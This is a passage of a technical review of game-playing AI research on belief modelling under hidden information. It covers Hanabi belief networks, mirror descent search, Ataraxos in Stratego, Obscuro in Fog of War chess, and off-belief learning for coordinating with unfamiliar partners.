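Sokota, Hu and colleagues point out that every particle can become impossible under this approach. The true history always fits the observations, but it may never have been in the sample. Suppose a filter starts with 1,000 random hands and each new observation rules out 90% of the remaining possibilities. After three observations, one of the original hands is left on average, and there is a 37% chance that none are. After four, that chance is 90%. Copying the surviving particles doesn't help, because the copies contain the same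 hidden cards. A larger sample only delays the problem, since handling one more observation of this kind takes ten times as many particles.

A program that uses a particle filter needs a fallback for when no particles remain. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, Sokota, Farina and colleagues use a filter with only ten particles in small versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. If any particles remain, the program simulates the rest of the game from each of them for every legal move. If none remain, it follows its blueprint, which chose moves at random in the main test.

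Searching with even this small sample reduced exploitability from 74 to 50 in Hex and from 78 to 50 in tic-tac-toe, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is better. The researchers measured this by training an opponent to exploit each program. These games are short, though, and the blueprint was random play, which is easy to improve on. The best policy in the comparison used no search and scored 20 in Hex and 15 in tic-tac-toe.

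### Predicting a hand card by card

*Learned Belief Search* uses a neural network to generate possible hands whenever the program needs them. The network predicts the player's hand one card at a time, from the oldest card to the newest:

P(c₁, …, c₅ | s) = P(c₁ | s) × P(c₂ | c₁, s) × … × P(c₅ | c₁, …, c₄, s)

Here c₁ is the oldest card and s is the player's action-observation history. Each prediction depends on the earlier cards, so the formula doesn't assume that the cards are independent. In the example with the two 5s, once the network has chosen the red 5 for the older card, it can give the newer card a probability of 0 of being the red 5, 1/3 of being the blue 5 and 2/3 of being a white 4. How close it comes to these values depends on its training.

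The training data comes from games in which every player follows the blueprint. One part of the network, an LSTM, condenses the player's observations into a list of numbers, and another part uses this list to predict the cards. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability it gives to the hand the player actually held. The program can generate new games throughout training, so the network doesn't just memorise a fixed set of examples.

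During play, the program samples hands from the network and removes any that contradict what the player can see. It then compares actions by simulation, as SPARTA does with exact beliefs. To save more time, it can stop each simulation after a few turns and use the blueprint network's estimate of the final score. The program also doesn't have to replay the game for every sampled hand, because the blueprint's LSTM takes in only public information.

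With simulations of between one and 16 turns, the method achieved 55% to 91% of the improvement from exact search, averaged over three blueprints of different strengths. It needed 35.8 to 4.6 times less computation. The results for the strongest of the three were:

| Beliefs | Length of simulations | Average score | Time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 24.08 | under 1 second |
| Learned | 1 turn | 24.26 | 6 seconds |
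| Learned | 4 turns | 24.41 | 14 seconds |
| Learned | 16 turns | 24.48 | 47 seconds |
| Learned | rest of the game | 24.42 | 121 seconds |
| Exact | rest of the game | 24.52 | 215 seconds |

Most of the speedup comes from the shorter simulations. When both methods simulate the rest of the game, the one with learned beliefs is less than twice as fast as the other.

Simulating the whole game gave a lower score than stopping after 16 turns. The paper suggests that longer simulations are more likely to lead the player into positions that rarely came up in training, where the belief network is less reliable. The network failed to produce enough legal hands, and the program returned to the blueprint, in 0.1% of games with full simulations and 0.0083% of games with shorter ones. This problem is hard to avoid because search is useful partly for finding good moves that the blueprint neglected.

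The advantage over exact search grows with hand size. With six cards each, the program scored 24.76, only 0.06 points less than with exact beliefs, and was about 42 times as fast. With seven cards, too many for exact search, learned beliefs raised the average score from 23.67 to 24.26 and took 58 seconds per game.

In a test on 1,000 games, the network's beliefs were much more accurate than grounded ones but less accurate than exact beliefs, especially late in the game. Training the network also takes time that could go towards a better blueprint. With 24 hours for both, the best split was about 18 hours for the blueprint and six for the belief network. When the blueprint got more time than that, it continued to improve, but search used it less effectively because the beliefs were too inaccurate.

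All of these results are for one searching player. If both players search independently, the average drops from 24.48 to 24.34, because the network's predictions assume that the partner follows the blueprint. That is still better than no search.

### Retraining the belief at every move

One could try to solve this problem by giving the belief network a description of each player's current policy. But that policy may itself be a neural network with millions of parameters, and Sokota, Hu and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to use one as an input. Their method, **belief fine-tuning**, retrains the belief network during the game. It repeats four steps each turn:

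1. Sample possible histories from the belief network for the previous turn.
2. Move each history forward by one turn, using the rules of the game and the policies that the players are actually following.
3. Work out what the players would observe in each case.
4. Starting from the original network, train it for a short time to predict the new histories from those observations.

The network doesn't take the policies as input, but they affect the examples it learns from. In Kuhn poker, suppose the examples come from 600 sampled deals, and Player 1 holds each of the three cards in 200 of them. If Player 1 always bets the king, never bets the queen and bets the jack one time in three, about 267 examples will contain a bet: 200 with the king and 67 with the jack. The network learns that when Player 1 bets, the probability of the king is about three in four. If Player 1 switches to betting every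 card, all 600 examples will contain a bet, and the network will learn that the three cards are equally likely after a bet.

Fine-tuning has an advantage over a particle filter because the network can generate histories that were not in the sample. But each round starts from the network's previous belief, so errors can carry over from one turn to the next. Simulating complete games from the start would avoid this bias, but after several turns hardly any of the simulated games would match everything the players had observed.

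Sokota, Hu and colleagues measured accuracy by **cross-entropy**, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the belief gave to the true card. Lower values are better. They tested three situations in Hanabi:

| Situation | Grounded belief (V0) | Network | Network with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An onlooker's belief when both players follow the blueprint | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
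| A player's belief about their own hand when only that player searches | 1.73 | 1.52 | 1.39 |
| An onlooker's belief when both players search | 2.12 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

The improvement was largest when both players searched, because the original network had not been trained on their new policies. If these figures use natural logarithms, the drop from 1.81 to 1.62 means the typical probability of the true card rose from 16% to 20%. Fine-tuning also helped when everyone followed the blueprint, even though the network had already trained extensively on such games. This is probably because a network of limited size can't represent every position well, and fine-tuning lets it specialise in the current one.

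Better beliefs led to higher scores. In the next experiment, both players used the joint search method of Fickinger and colleagues, which retrains the blueprint for the current situation. The table gives average scores for the standard game, which has eight hint tokens, and for a harder version with two.

| Beliefs | Eight hint tokens | Two hint tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 24.23 | 22.99 |
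| Network | 24.35 | 23.35 |
| Network with fine-tuning | 24.58 | 23.69 |
| Exact | 24.62 | 23.76 |

In both versions, fine-tuning gave the team about 90% of the improvement that exact beliefs made possible. Without fine-tuning, the team got 31% of that improvement with eight tokens and 47% with two.

The researchers also compared the programs' estimates of how much they would gain from search. Each program simulates the rest of the game from its belief, once with the new policy and once with the blueprint. With exact beliefs, this measures the true improvement. The estimates with fine-tuned beliefs were close to it, though somewhat high towards the end of the game. With the original network, they were much too high throughout. Search picks the policy that scores best under the belief, so it tends to favour policies that benefit from the belief's errors. The estimated gain can therefore be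 large when the new policy is hardly better than the blueprint.

In the seven-card version, joint search with the original network scored 23.71, barely above the blueprint's 23.67. Fine-tuning the network raised this to 24.18, but search by a single player also scored 24.18 with fine-tuning, and scored 24.14 without it. The simpler method in *Learned Belief Search* had already scored 24.26, starting from a blueprint that also averaged 23.67.

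Fine-tuning is also slow because the program makes 10,000 small adjustments to the network at each decision. Sokota, Farina and colleagues report that joint search with fine-tuning took 310 seconds per move in the seven-card game. A single player using simulations and an unchanged belief network took about one second.

### Keeping the policy close to the belief

In 2023, Sokota, Farina and colleagues found a way for all players to search with less computation. They kept the belief network fixed and limited how far search could move each player's policy from the blueprint. If the policies change only slightly, beliefs that assume the blueprint remain nearly correct.

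Their program, mirror descent search, first estimates the value q(a) of each action by simulation. It then adjusts the blueprint's probabilities:

π_new(a) ∝ π(a) × e^(ηq(a))

The step size η determines how strongly the program responds to differences in value. Suppose the blueprint gives a hint 60% of the time and discards 40% of the time, and search estimates that discarding is worth 0.1 points more. With η = 1, the probability of discarding rises to 42%. With η = 30, it rises to 93%. If the difference is only 0.01 points, the probability rises to just 47% even with η = 30, so a small and possibly mistaken advantage doesn't override the blueprint.

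Sokota, Farina and colleagues prove that if all players make this adjustment at every decision, using accurate values, a small enough step can't lower the team's expected score. The blueprint must give every action some probability, because the adjustment multiplies those probabilities and can't raise one from zero. The proof doesn't specify how small the step must be. In practice, the program played the action with the highest adjusted probability. In the seven-card game, very small steps made little difference, while very large ones helped less than intermediate ones and could lower the score.

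The results were good for such a fast method:

| Version of Hanabi | Search by both players | Beliefs | Time per move | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cards | SPARTA | Exact | 450 seconds | 24.61 |
| | Joint search | Exact | 180 seconds | 24.62 |
| | Mirror descent | Fixed network | 2 seconds | 24.62 |
| Seven cards | Joint search | Fine-tuned network | 310 seconds | 24.18 |
| | Mirror descent | Fixed network | 2 seconds | 24.28 |

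The mirror descent program started from a different blueprint with almost the same score. It is fast partly because it skips a check that the other methods use to confirm that a new move is better than the blueprint's.

### Ataraxos and Stratego

The same idea has since worked in Stratego, which has far more hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, Ataraxos, whose belief network predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, row by row, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones.

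The network's input includes the grounded probability of each type, calculated as if the opponent had arranged and moved their pieces at random. It also includes a record of which pieces have threatened, fled from or protected others, so the network can learn, for example, what kind of piece a player tends to protect. The researchers trained it on games that the finished program played against itself. They used dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to make it more reliable in the unfamiliar positions that human opponents might create.

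Before each move, Ataraxos searches as follows:

1. It samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network. The number is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so with 20 legal moves it samples 50 arrangements.
2. It tries every legal move in every sampled arrangement and simulates the next 39 moves, using its own policy for both players.
3. It estimates the value of each move by averaging a neural network's assessments of the resulting positions.
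4. It adjusts its policy using these values, while keeping it close to the original policy and, more weakly, to random play. It then picks a move at random from the adjusted probabilities.

Values range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. At the settings the researchers chose, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies a move's relative odds by about 1.6, and an advantage of 0.1 multiplies them by about 94. A search takes 1.26 seconds on one high-end graphics processor.

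The researchers measured the effect of each part in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%.

| Version | Elo rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search with learned beliefs | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Search with beliefs that assume random play | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search with learned beliefs, without staying close to the original policy | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

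Replacing the learned beliefs made the program 70 points weaker, which is more than half of the benefit of search, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Removing the link to the original policy made it 485 points weaker and left it much worse than with no search at all. According to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, search then exploits peculiarities of the program's own policy that other opponents don't share.

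In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses from game to game. At the world championship the following month, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Training all of its networks cost less than $8,000.

Another match gives some evidence that search helps against people. In Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego, the program without search beat Niemeijer 26 to 21, with three draws. With search, it won 31 to 14, with five draws, even though he had already had 50 games to learn its style. These games show that the beliefs can be useful even if the opponent doesn't play like the program, but not that the beliefs about human players were accurate.

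Ataraxos also plays Hanabi, with the same design of belief network as *Learned Belief Search*. In that earlier work, the score fell when a second player searched. With limited policy changes, it rises:

| Players | No one searches | One player searches | Everyone searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.454 | 24.614 | 24.654 |
| 3 | 24.612 | 24.780 | 24.863 |
| 4 | 24.466 | 24.683 | 24.852 |
| 5 | 23.485 | 24.008 | 24.410 |

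The average score increased with each additional player who searched. The benefit was largest in the five-player game, where the share of perfect games rose from 27% to 58%. In teams this large, SPARTA can't let every player search.

### What each method needs to know about policies

Grounded beliefs need no information about the players' policies. The other methods need it in different forms and at different times:

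| Method | Information about policies | What happens if a policy changes during play |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded beliefs (V0 and V1) | None | The beliefs stay the same |
| BAD | The prescription for each turn, which all players must know | The program uses the new prescription |
| Particle filter | The probability of each observed action in every particle | The program uses the new probabilities |
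| *Learned Belief Search* | Many games played with the blueprint, before the real game begins | The beliefs become inaccurate |
| Belief fine-tuning | Games for the initial training, then the current policies on every turn | The network retrains on the new policies |
| Mirror descent search and Ataraxos | Games played with the original policy, before the real game begins | The beliefs become slightly inaccurate, so search limits the change |

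BAD, particle filters and fine-tuning can adapt to a change of policy only if the program can work out what the new policy would do in situations that didn't occur. Teammates who run the same program can do this for each other, but a player can't do it for an opponent whose policy is secret.

Another limitation of fine-tuning is that the program must retrain the network for every public belief it needs. This is practical when a search needs only the belief about the current position. But DeepStack and ReBeL also evaluate many public beliefs that might arise later, and Sokota, Hu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be too slow for such programs.

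## Strong play without the full set of possible histories

DeepStack and ReBeL plan from beliefs that cover every history consistent with the public information. In Fog of War chess, such a belief might have to cover more than 10¹⁸ positions. Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for this game, beat the top-ranked human player without computing such a belief. It keeps a complete list of the positions consistent with its own observations and bases each search on a few hundred of them.

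The game has no check or checkmate. Players win by capturing the opposing king, so they can lose to an attack they never saw.

### Nine levels of "I think that you think"

The nine-link chain described earlier shows why common knowledge is so hard to compute here. Zhang and Sandholm found it between two positions after only two moves by each player.

Suppose the first position is the true one. Both players know that the second is false, both know that the other knows this, and so on through eight levels of knowledge. The ninth level fails, so the players do not have common knowledge that the second position is false. A computer search found no shorter chain between the two positions. It also found that connected positions at this stage of the game are at most ten links apart.

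A program that relied on common knowledge would have to work out this connection before searching from either position. Zhang and Sandholm instead assume that knowledge this deep makes essentially no difference to good play.

### Which positions Obscuro keeps

Let I be the player's information set, and let Iᵏ contain every position fewer than k links away from a member of I. Then I¹ is I itself, and I² adds the positions that, as far as the player knows, the opponent might consider possible. Removing the limit on links gives the common-knowledge set.

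Obscuro keeps I² and drops the rest, a method called **knowledge-limited subgame solving**. It ignores a position if it knows that the opponent knows the position to be false. (One sentence in the paper adds a third level of knowledge, but the formal definition stops at two.)

The earlier game with a hidden number n from 1 to 100, which each player can narrow down to at most two possibilities, shows how much this can shrink the set a player tracks. If n is 4, Player 1 knows that it is 4 or 5. Player 2 would know that it is 3 or 4 if n is 4, and that it is 5 or 6 if n is 5. Player 1 therefore keeps 3, 4, 5 and 6 and drops the other 96 numbers, although the common-knowledge set contains all 100.

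The paper's example is a small game tree with five nodes at the same depth. Player 1 is at node A and knows it.

| Node | Links from A | What Obscuro does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | keeps it |
| B | 1 | keeps it |
| C, D and E | 2 or more, or no connection | drops them |

One of the three dropped nodes has no connection to A, so a traditional method could drop it too. It would have to keep the other two because they belong to the common-knowledge set.

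Player 1 knows that B is false but still has to consider it, because Player 2 may believe it. In one game that Obscuro played against itself, White knew the exact position and captured on d6 with a bishop, although Black could recapture. Black couldn't see the white queen. If it was on d1, it protected the bishop, and Black would lose a queen by recapturing. The white queen was somewhere else, so the capture was a bluff. To find this move, the program had to consider a position it knew was false. A program that assumed its opponent could see the whole board would have rejected the move.

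### How Obscuro chooses a move

1. It updates its list of possible positions by going through the moves the opponent could have made.
2. It keeps the relevant part of its search tree from the previous turn. If this contains fewer than 256 of the possible positions, it adds others at random until it reaches 256 or runs out. For each added position, it assumes that the opponent can see the whole board.
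3. It repeatedly improves both players' policies in this reduced game, while adding further moves to the tree. Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess engine, scores the new positions as if nothing were hidden.
4. When time runs out, it plays its preferred move or chooses at random among at most three. It needs some randomness because an opponent who could predict every move would in effect be playing ordinary chess with full sight of the board.

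With five seconds per move, Obscuro's search tree had about 1.07 million nodes on average and reached almost 11 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. The five seconds exclude the time needed to list the possible positions. For its matches against people, Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

The list of positions has no probabilities attached. The program does use rough odds in part of its calculation, where it weighs the different things the opponent might have seen and done. If there are m such possibilities, and its previous search gave possibility J a share y(J) of the total probability, the new weight is

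α(J) = ½ × (y(J) + 1/m)

With four possibilities, one with a share of 70% gets a weight of 0.475, and one with a share of zero still gets 0.125. The part of the weight that comes from the share is a crude version of the policy factor, since it depends on how Obscuro predicted its opponent would play. When Obscuro calculates that its policy is safe against all the possibilities, it drops the weights and prepares for the one that is best for the opponent.

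### Results against programs and people

Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the best earlier program, built by Zhang and Sandholm in 2021. It then won 97 of 100 completed games against people rated 1450 to 2006. In August 2024, it beat the top-ranked player, rated 2318, by 16 games to 4. That result is compatible with a long-run win rate from about 56% to 94%, so it shows that Obscuro was stronger but not by how much.

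They also played the full program against versions with one part changed:

| Change | Games | Score of the full program |
|---|---|---|
| A much simpler way to score positions, in place of Stockfish | 1,000 | 81.9% |
| Fewer limits on random choice between moves | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| The program's own policy stays fixed in positions it knows to be false | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Both players explore new moves as the tree grows, instead of one at a time | 10,000 | 53.3% |
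| Equal weights for everything the opponent might have seen and done | 10,000 | 53.3% |

Stockfish contributed a great deal. But the version without it, which only counted material and visible squares, still scored 55.0% against the 2021 program, so the new search method also helped. None of these tests restored the dropped positions, so they don't measure how much ignoring them weakens Obscuro's play.

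### When a dropped position matters

The number game shows how the method can go wrong. If n were 3, Player 1 couldn't tell it from 2 and would have to act the same way in both cases. But Player 1 has dropped 2, so they work out a policy for 3 as if they would know the number exactly. When n is 4, Player 2 thinks it may be 3 and bases their reply partly on what Player 1 would do if it were. Player 1 may therefore predict the wrong reply.

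Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that their method has no general guarantee. They had already constructed a game in which searching with the 2021 version could give a worse policy than not searching. They argue that the method is often sound in practice, and that the usual notion of safety, doing no worse than a blueprint for the whole game, doesn't fit Obscuro well. Obscuro has no such blueprint, only the unfinished calculation from its previous turn, which is easy to improve on. A variant with a guarantee exists, but it has to stay close to that poor starting point. It also drops everything outside I, so it would miss long-term bluffs.

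This is a reasonable defence of the design, though the evidence for soundness is limited. In medium-sized games, where a computer can calculate exploitability, the 2021 version lowered it in every practical game tested. But those games didn't necessarily have long chains of knowledge, which are where the method drops the most. The human matches don't settle the question either, because the top-ranked player had one night to study the first ten games, which is little time to find a systematic weakness.

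### Acting on observations alone

Some programs don't list possible positions. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes one for an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Players see only the cells they own and the cells next to them, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and units.

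The program is a neural network with 15 million parameters. It takes in what the player sees now, some remembered facts (such as the location of the enemy general once the player has found it), and the opponent's scoreboard totals for the last 512 turns. It outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its training does not require it to predict what is in the hidden cells.

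A player can infer a lot from the totals. For example, if the opponent loses 45 units and gains one cell of land in a turn without fighting the player, they have probably captured a castle. Neutral castles start with 40 to 50 units, and capturing one uses up as many units as it holds. Castles produce units, so the player should expect a stronger attack later. A network can learn to respond to this pattern without representing where the castle might be.

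The network learned entirely by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. At first it almost never found the enemy general by chance, so Straka and colleagues started training with the generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance in stages. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program then came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months on the public server, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

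Speed may explain part of that margin, because each turn lasts only half a second in the browser version. The researchers also chose which facts the program would store, rather than giving it the raw history. Still, the result shows that a network with no explicit belief or list of possibilities can play a game with a great deal of hidden information better than any known human.

### Searching from a sample

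Other programs do search, but only from sampled positions. The simplest version solves each sampled position as if nothing were hidden, then averages the results. This leads to an error called **strategy fusion**. Suppose a player can take 0.7 points or guess the result of a hidden coin flip for one point. In each sample the program can see the coin, so it always guesses correctly and scores 1. It therefore calculates that guessing is worth 1 point on average and turns down the 0.7, when the true value of guessing is 0.5.

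*MAPLE* reduces this problem by using one search tree for all the sampled positions. The program tries the same sequence of moves in each position, discards the positions where a move is illegal, and averages a neural network's assessments of the rest. In the coin example, "heads" would score 1 in one sample and 0 in the other, giving the correct average of 0.5.

Against the same opponents, this approach won more often than an earlier program that searches each sample separately. In Phantom Go, where players can't see each other's stones, the win rate rose from 59% to 88%. In Dark Hex, a version of the board game Hex that also hides the opponent's stones, it rose from 68% to 82%.

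The tradeoff is that MAPLE does not use correct probabilities. One version uses a second network to pick the candidate positions that best match what the player has observed. This favours plausible positions, but always taking the closest matches can leave out less likely ones completely. The average then gives all the chosen positions equal weight.

Rubin tested search from samples in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The reigning champion program, ByteRL, doesn't search. Rubin trained a network to imitate the runner-up instead, and added a search that works as follows:

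1. The program generates up to 24 plans for its whole turn.
2. It samples up to 384 combinations of cards that the opponent might hold or draw. Half of the weight comes from the runner-up's habits in building decks, and half treats all available cards as equally likely. The program discards combinations that the rules exclude.
3. For each plan and each combination, it simulates the opponent's next turn and uses the network to evaluate the result.
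4. It carries out the plan with the best average.

All this takes less than a fifth of a second. The program won 51.35% of 10,000 games in which both sides had identical decks (95% confidence interval: 50.37% to 52.33%). Without search, the same network won 26.8%.

In tests without a time limit, sampling more than 32 combinations brought no further benefit. Rubin found that different samples usually led to the same winner, which may be why so few were enough. A game whose outcome often depended on one hidden card would probably need more samples.

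A search based on such rough beliefs could have been easy to exploit, so Rubin also trained attackers against fixed versions of the programs. The attackers eventually won 90% of their games against ByteRL, but only 62% against the search with 16 samples and 69% against the search with 64. These results are encouraging, but a different attacker might have done better. The tested versions of the search also knew the opponent's deck list and searched less than the version that beat ByteRL. That version used a graphics processor and about 0.9 GB of memory, well over the competition's limit of 256 MB.

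### How much better beliefs would help

Strong play clearly doesn't require a public belief, since Obscuro and the Generals.io program beat the best human players without one. But this doesn't mean that accurate beliefs are of no use. In several cases, researchers improved a program's beliefs and left the rest unchanged, and each time it played better:

| Program | Cruder belief | Better belief | Effect |
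|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's program, against ByteRL | Any available card is equally likely | Based on the runner-up's deck-building habits | Win rate rises from 50.5% to 56.6% |
| | The runner-up's habits | The opponent's exact deck list | Win rate rises from 56.6% to 59.6% |
| Obscuro | Equal weights for what the opponent might have seen and done | Half of the weight comes from the previous search | Scores 53.3% against the cruder version |
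| Ataraxos, in Stratego | Assumes random play | Learned from self-play | Gains 70 Elo points |

None of these comparisons includes an exact belief. Even with the exact deck list, Rubin's program can't determine which of those cards the opponent has drawn, and it doesn't adjust the odds for how the opponent has played. In Fog of War chess, an exact belief would require both the list of possible positions and the opponent's policy, including what the opponent would have done after seeing something else. Obscuro estimates that policy again on every turn, and only for the part of the game it searches, so it lacks the complete policy it needs to calculate the right probabilities.

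Hanabi is small enough to compare play with and without exact beliefs, but the evidence is mixed. In the two-player game, Fan and Farina's network, which doesn't use explicit beliefs, scores higher than the best search with exact beliefs. However, that search started from a weaker network, and searching with exact beliefs might improve Fan and Farina's network too.

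## Beliefs about players whose policy is unknown

To learn anything from another player's choices, a player needs to know how the other player makes them. Teammates who train together can know this, but someone who plays with a stranger has to guess, and a wrong guess can do more harm than ignoring the stranger's reasons.

### One hint under two conventions

Suppose Ann tells Ben that his third card is green. The green stack is at 1, and Ben can tell from the cards he sees that his card is either one of the two green 2s, which are playable, or the green 5, which is not. His conclusion should depend on how Ann uses colour hints. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a "play" convention, in which players name a card's colour only if the card is playable. Under a "keep" convention, they do so only to warn that a card is the last of its kind.

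| How Ben interprets the hint | Green 2 | Green 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal content only | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "Play" convention | 1 | 0 |
| "Keep" convention | 0 | 1 |

If Ann follows the "keep" convention and Ben assumes the "play" convention, his update gives probability zero to the card he holds. He plays the green 5, so the team loses a life and can score at most 24. If he had taken the hint literally, he would have known that the play had a one in three chance of failing.

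More evidence can't correct this belief. Suppose Ben waits, and Ann then tells him that the card is a 5. Each update multiplies the previous probabilities, so the green 5 stays at zero, and the new hint rules out the green 2 as well. Every hand now has probability zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

Ben can protect himself by allowing for both conventions. If he thinks the "play" convention is 90% likely and the "keep" convention 10% likely, the weights are 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6 for the green 2 and 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.033 for the green 5. He is now about 95% sure the card is playable, which is still wrong, but Ann's second hint would correct him and reveal which convention she uses. This works only if he has thought of her convention in advance.

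*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) applies a similar idea to neural networks. It trains belief networks on games played by six or twelve policies instead of one, then tests them on policies they have not seen. But nobody knows how to choose a collection of policies that covers every likely partner. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues raise the same problem about training players with many partners.

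Real programs use hints in different ways. Fukushima and colleagues describe three programs that people have played with. One, called Outer, gives hints that tell its partner something new. Another, called Intentional, chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from its partner. Someone who treated Outer's hints as instructions could make the same mistake as Ben.

### Why separately trained programs clash

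Training by self-play tends to produce arbitrary conventions. BAD's players learned that a red or yellow hint usually means "play your newest card", but nothing in the rules favours those colours, and another training run might have produced a convention that used blue and green. Researchers measure this problem with **cross-play**, in which they train a program several times from different random starting points and pair players from different runs. **Zero-shot coordination** is the goal of playing well with a partner one has never trained with.

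The difference can be enormous. In results that Hu and colleagues published in 2021, SAD averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

An earlier remedy, Other-Play, relabels the colours at random for each player during training, so that conventions tied to a particular colour stop working. Researchers must know in advance which features of the game are interchangeable, and the method doesn't prevent other kinds of arbitrary conventions.

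### How off-belief learning works

Off-belief learning separates two assumptions that self-play combines. When a player interprets past actions, it assumes that everyone has followed a fixed policy, π₀. When it plans ahead, it assumes that everyone will follow the policy it is now learning, π₁. The value of action a for a player with action-observation history s is therefore

Q(a | s) = Σ b₀(h) × V₁(h, a)

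Here b₀(h) is the private belief the player would have if everyone had followed π₀ so far, and V₁(h, a) is the expected score if the player takes action a in history h and everyone follows π₁ afterwards. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

π₁(a | s) ∝ e^(Q(a | s)/T)

The lower the temperature T, the more consistently the player picks the best action.

If π₀ is random play, past choices reveal nothing about a player's reasons, so b₀ is a grounded belief. Ben would give the green 2 a probability of 2/3, and Ann, who knows this, might use another hint to tell him the card's rank.

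Hu and colleagues use a small game to show why the two assumptions must differ. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is or decline. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining earns 0.5. Alice can switch a light on, leave it off, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point.

- *Self-play* produces a code, such as "on" for cat. Half of the training runs choose the opposite code, so separately trained pairs score either 10 or −10.
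- *Learning the best response to a random partner* makes Alice end the game for 1 point, because a random Bob would waste anything she showed him.
- *Off-belief learning* makes Alice pay. Bob treats the light as random, so it doesn't help him, but if he sees the animal he will guess correctly. The team scores 10 − 5 = 5, even when Alice and Bob come from different training runs.

For any given π₀ and T, there is exactly one π₁, because the beliefs depend only on π₀ and a program can therefore work backwards from the last move. It can't do this in ordinary team games, where the value of a late move depends on the policy behind the earlier ones. The result requires players to act one at a time. If two players move simultaneously and score by making the same choice, separate runs may settle on different choices.

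In Hanabi, training starts with a belief network, like the one in *Learned Belief Search*, that learns from games played with π₀. The policy π₁ is then trained on imagined positions. At each turn, the program draws a possible hand from the belief network, simulates the player's action and the partner's reply as if that hand were real, and learns from the result. Any conventions π₁ develops therefore don't affect how it interprets earlier actions.

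### What repeating it adds

A player who ignores the reasons for its partner's moves misses a lot of information, so Hu and colleagues repeat the process. The level-1 policy becomes π₀ for level 2, and so on. A level-2 player assumes its partner has been making sensible moves and sharing useful facts. For example, if the partner passes up a move that looks good, the player infers the partner can see something wrong with it.

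The table gives the 2021 results for two-player Hanabi, in which teams that lost all their lives scored zero. The last column shows the results with Clone Bot, a network trained to imitate people on a gaming website.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
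| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores almost 21 points without any conventions. Players at this level know both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they play. Level 2 adds most of what inference from actions can contribute, and cross-play scores stay close to self-play scores at every level. Scores with Clone Bot are much lower, which suggests that agreeing with other runs of the same method is easier than understanding people. Hu and colleagues note that people adapt to each other during a game, which their method doesn't do.

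### Cross-play in Hanabi since 2021

A much simpler method has since almost closed the gap. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained players with a standard learning algorithm and an unusually large bonus for randomness. After training, the players always took the action with the highest probability under their policy.

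The bonus discourages early commitment to arbitrary choices. Suppose two players choose A, B or C at the same time. They score 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either player chooses C. Each self-play run settles on A or B, so players from separate runs average zero when paired. With a large enough bonus, A and B stay equally likely and every run learns to prefer C, which guarantees 1 point.

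| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

Forkel and colleagues also trained a new version of off-belief learning to level 6. It scored 24.30 in two-player cross-play, but each run took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor, compared with just over 40 for their own method.

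In an idealised setting where the program stores separate probabilities for every situation, a large enough bonus provably always leads to the same policy, though that policy may be poor. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where the penalty for showing Bob the animal is 8 points, the best safe plan earns 2 points. But a bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary codes also makes Bob's guesses so unreliable that Alice learns to end the game for 1 point.

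### The Yōkai Learning Environment

In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling (2025) introduced a test based on another cooperative card game, initially to fill gaps in how researchers measure reasoning about other players' beliefs. Cross-play in Hanabi was nearly perfect by the time of the published version, and Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) gave this as a reason for needing a harder test.

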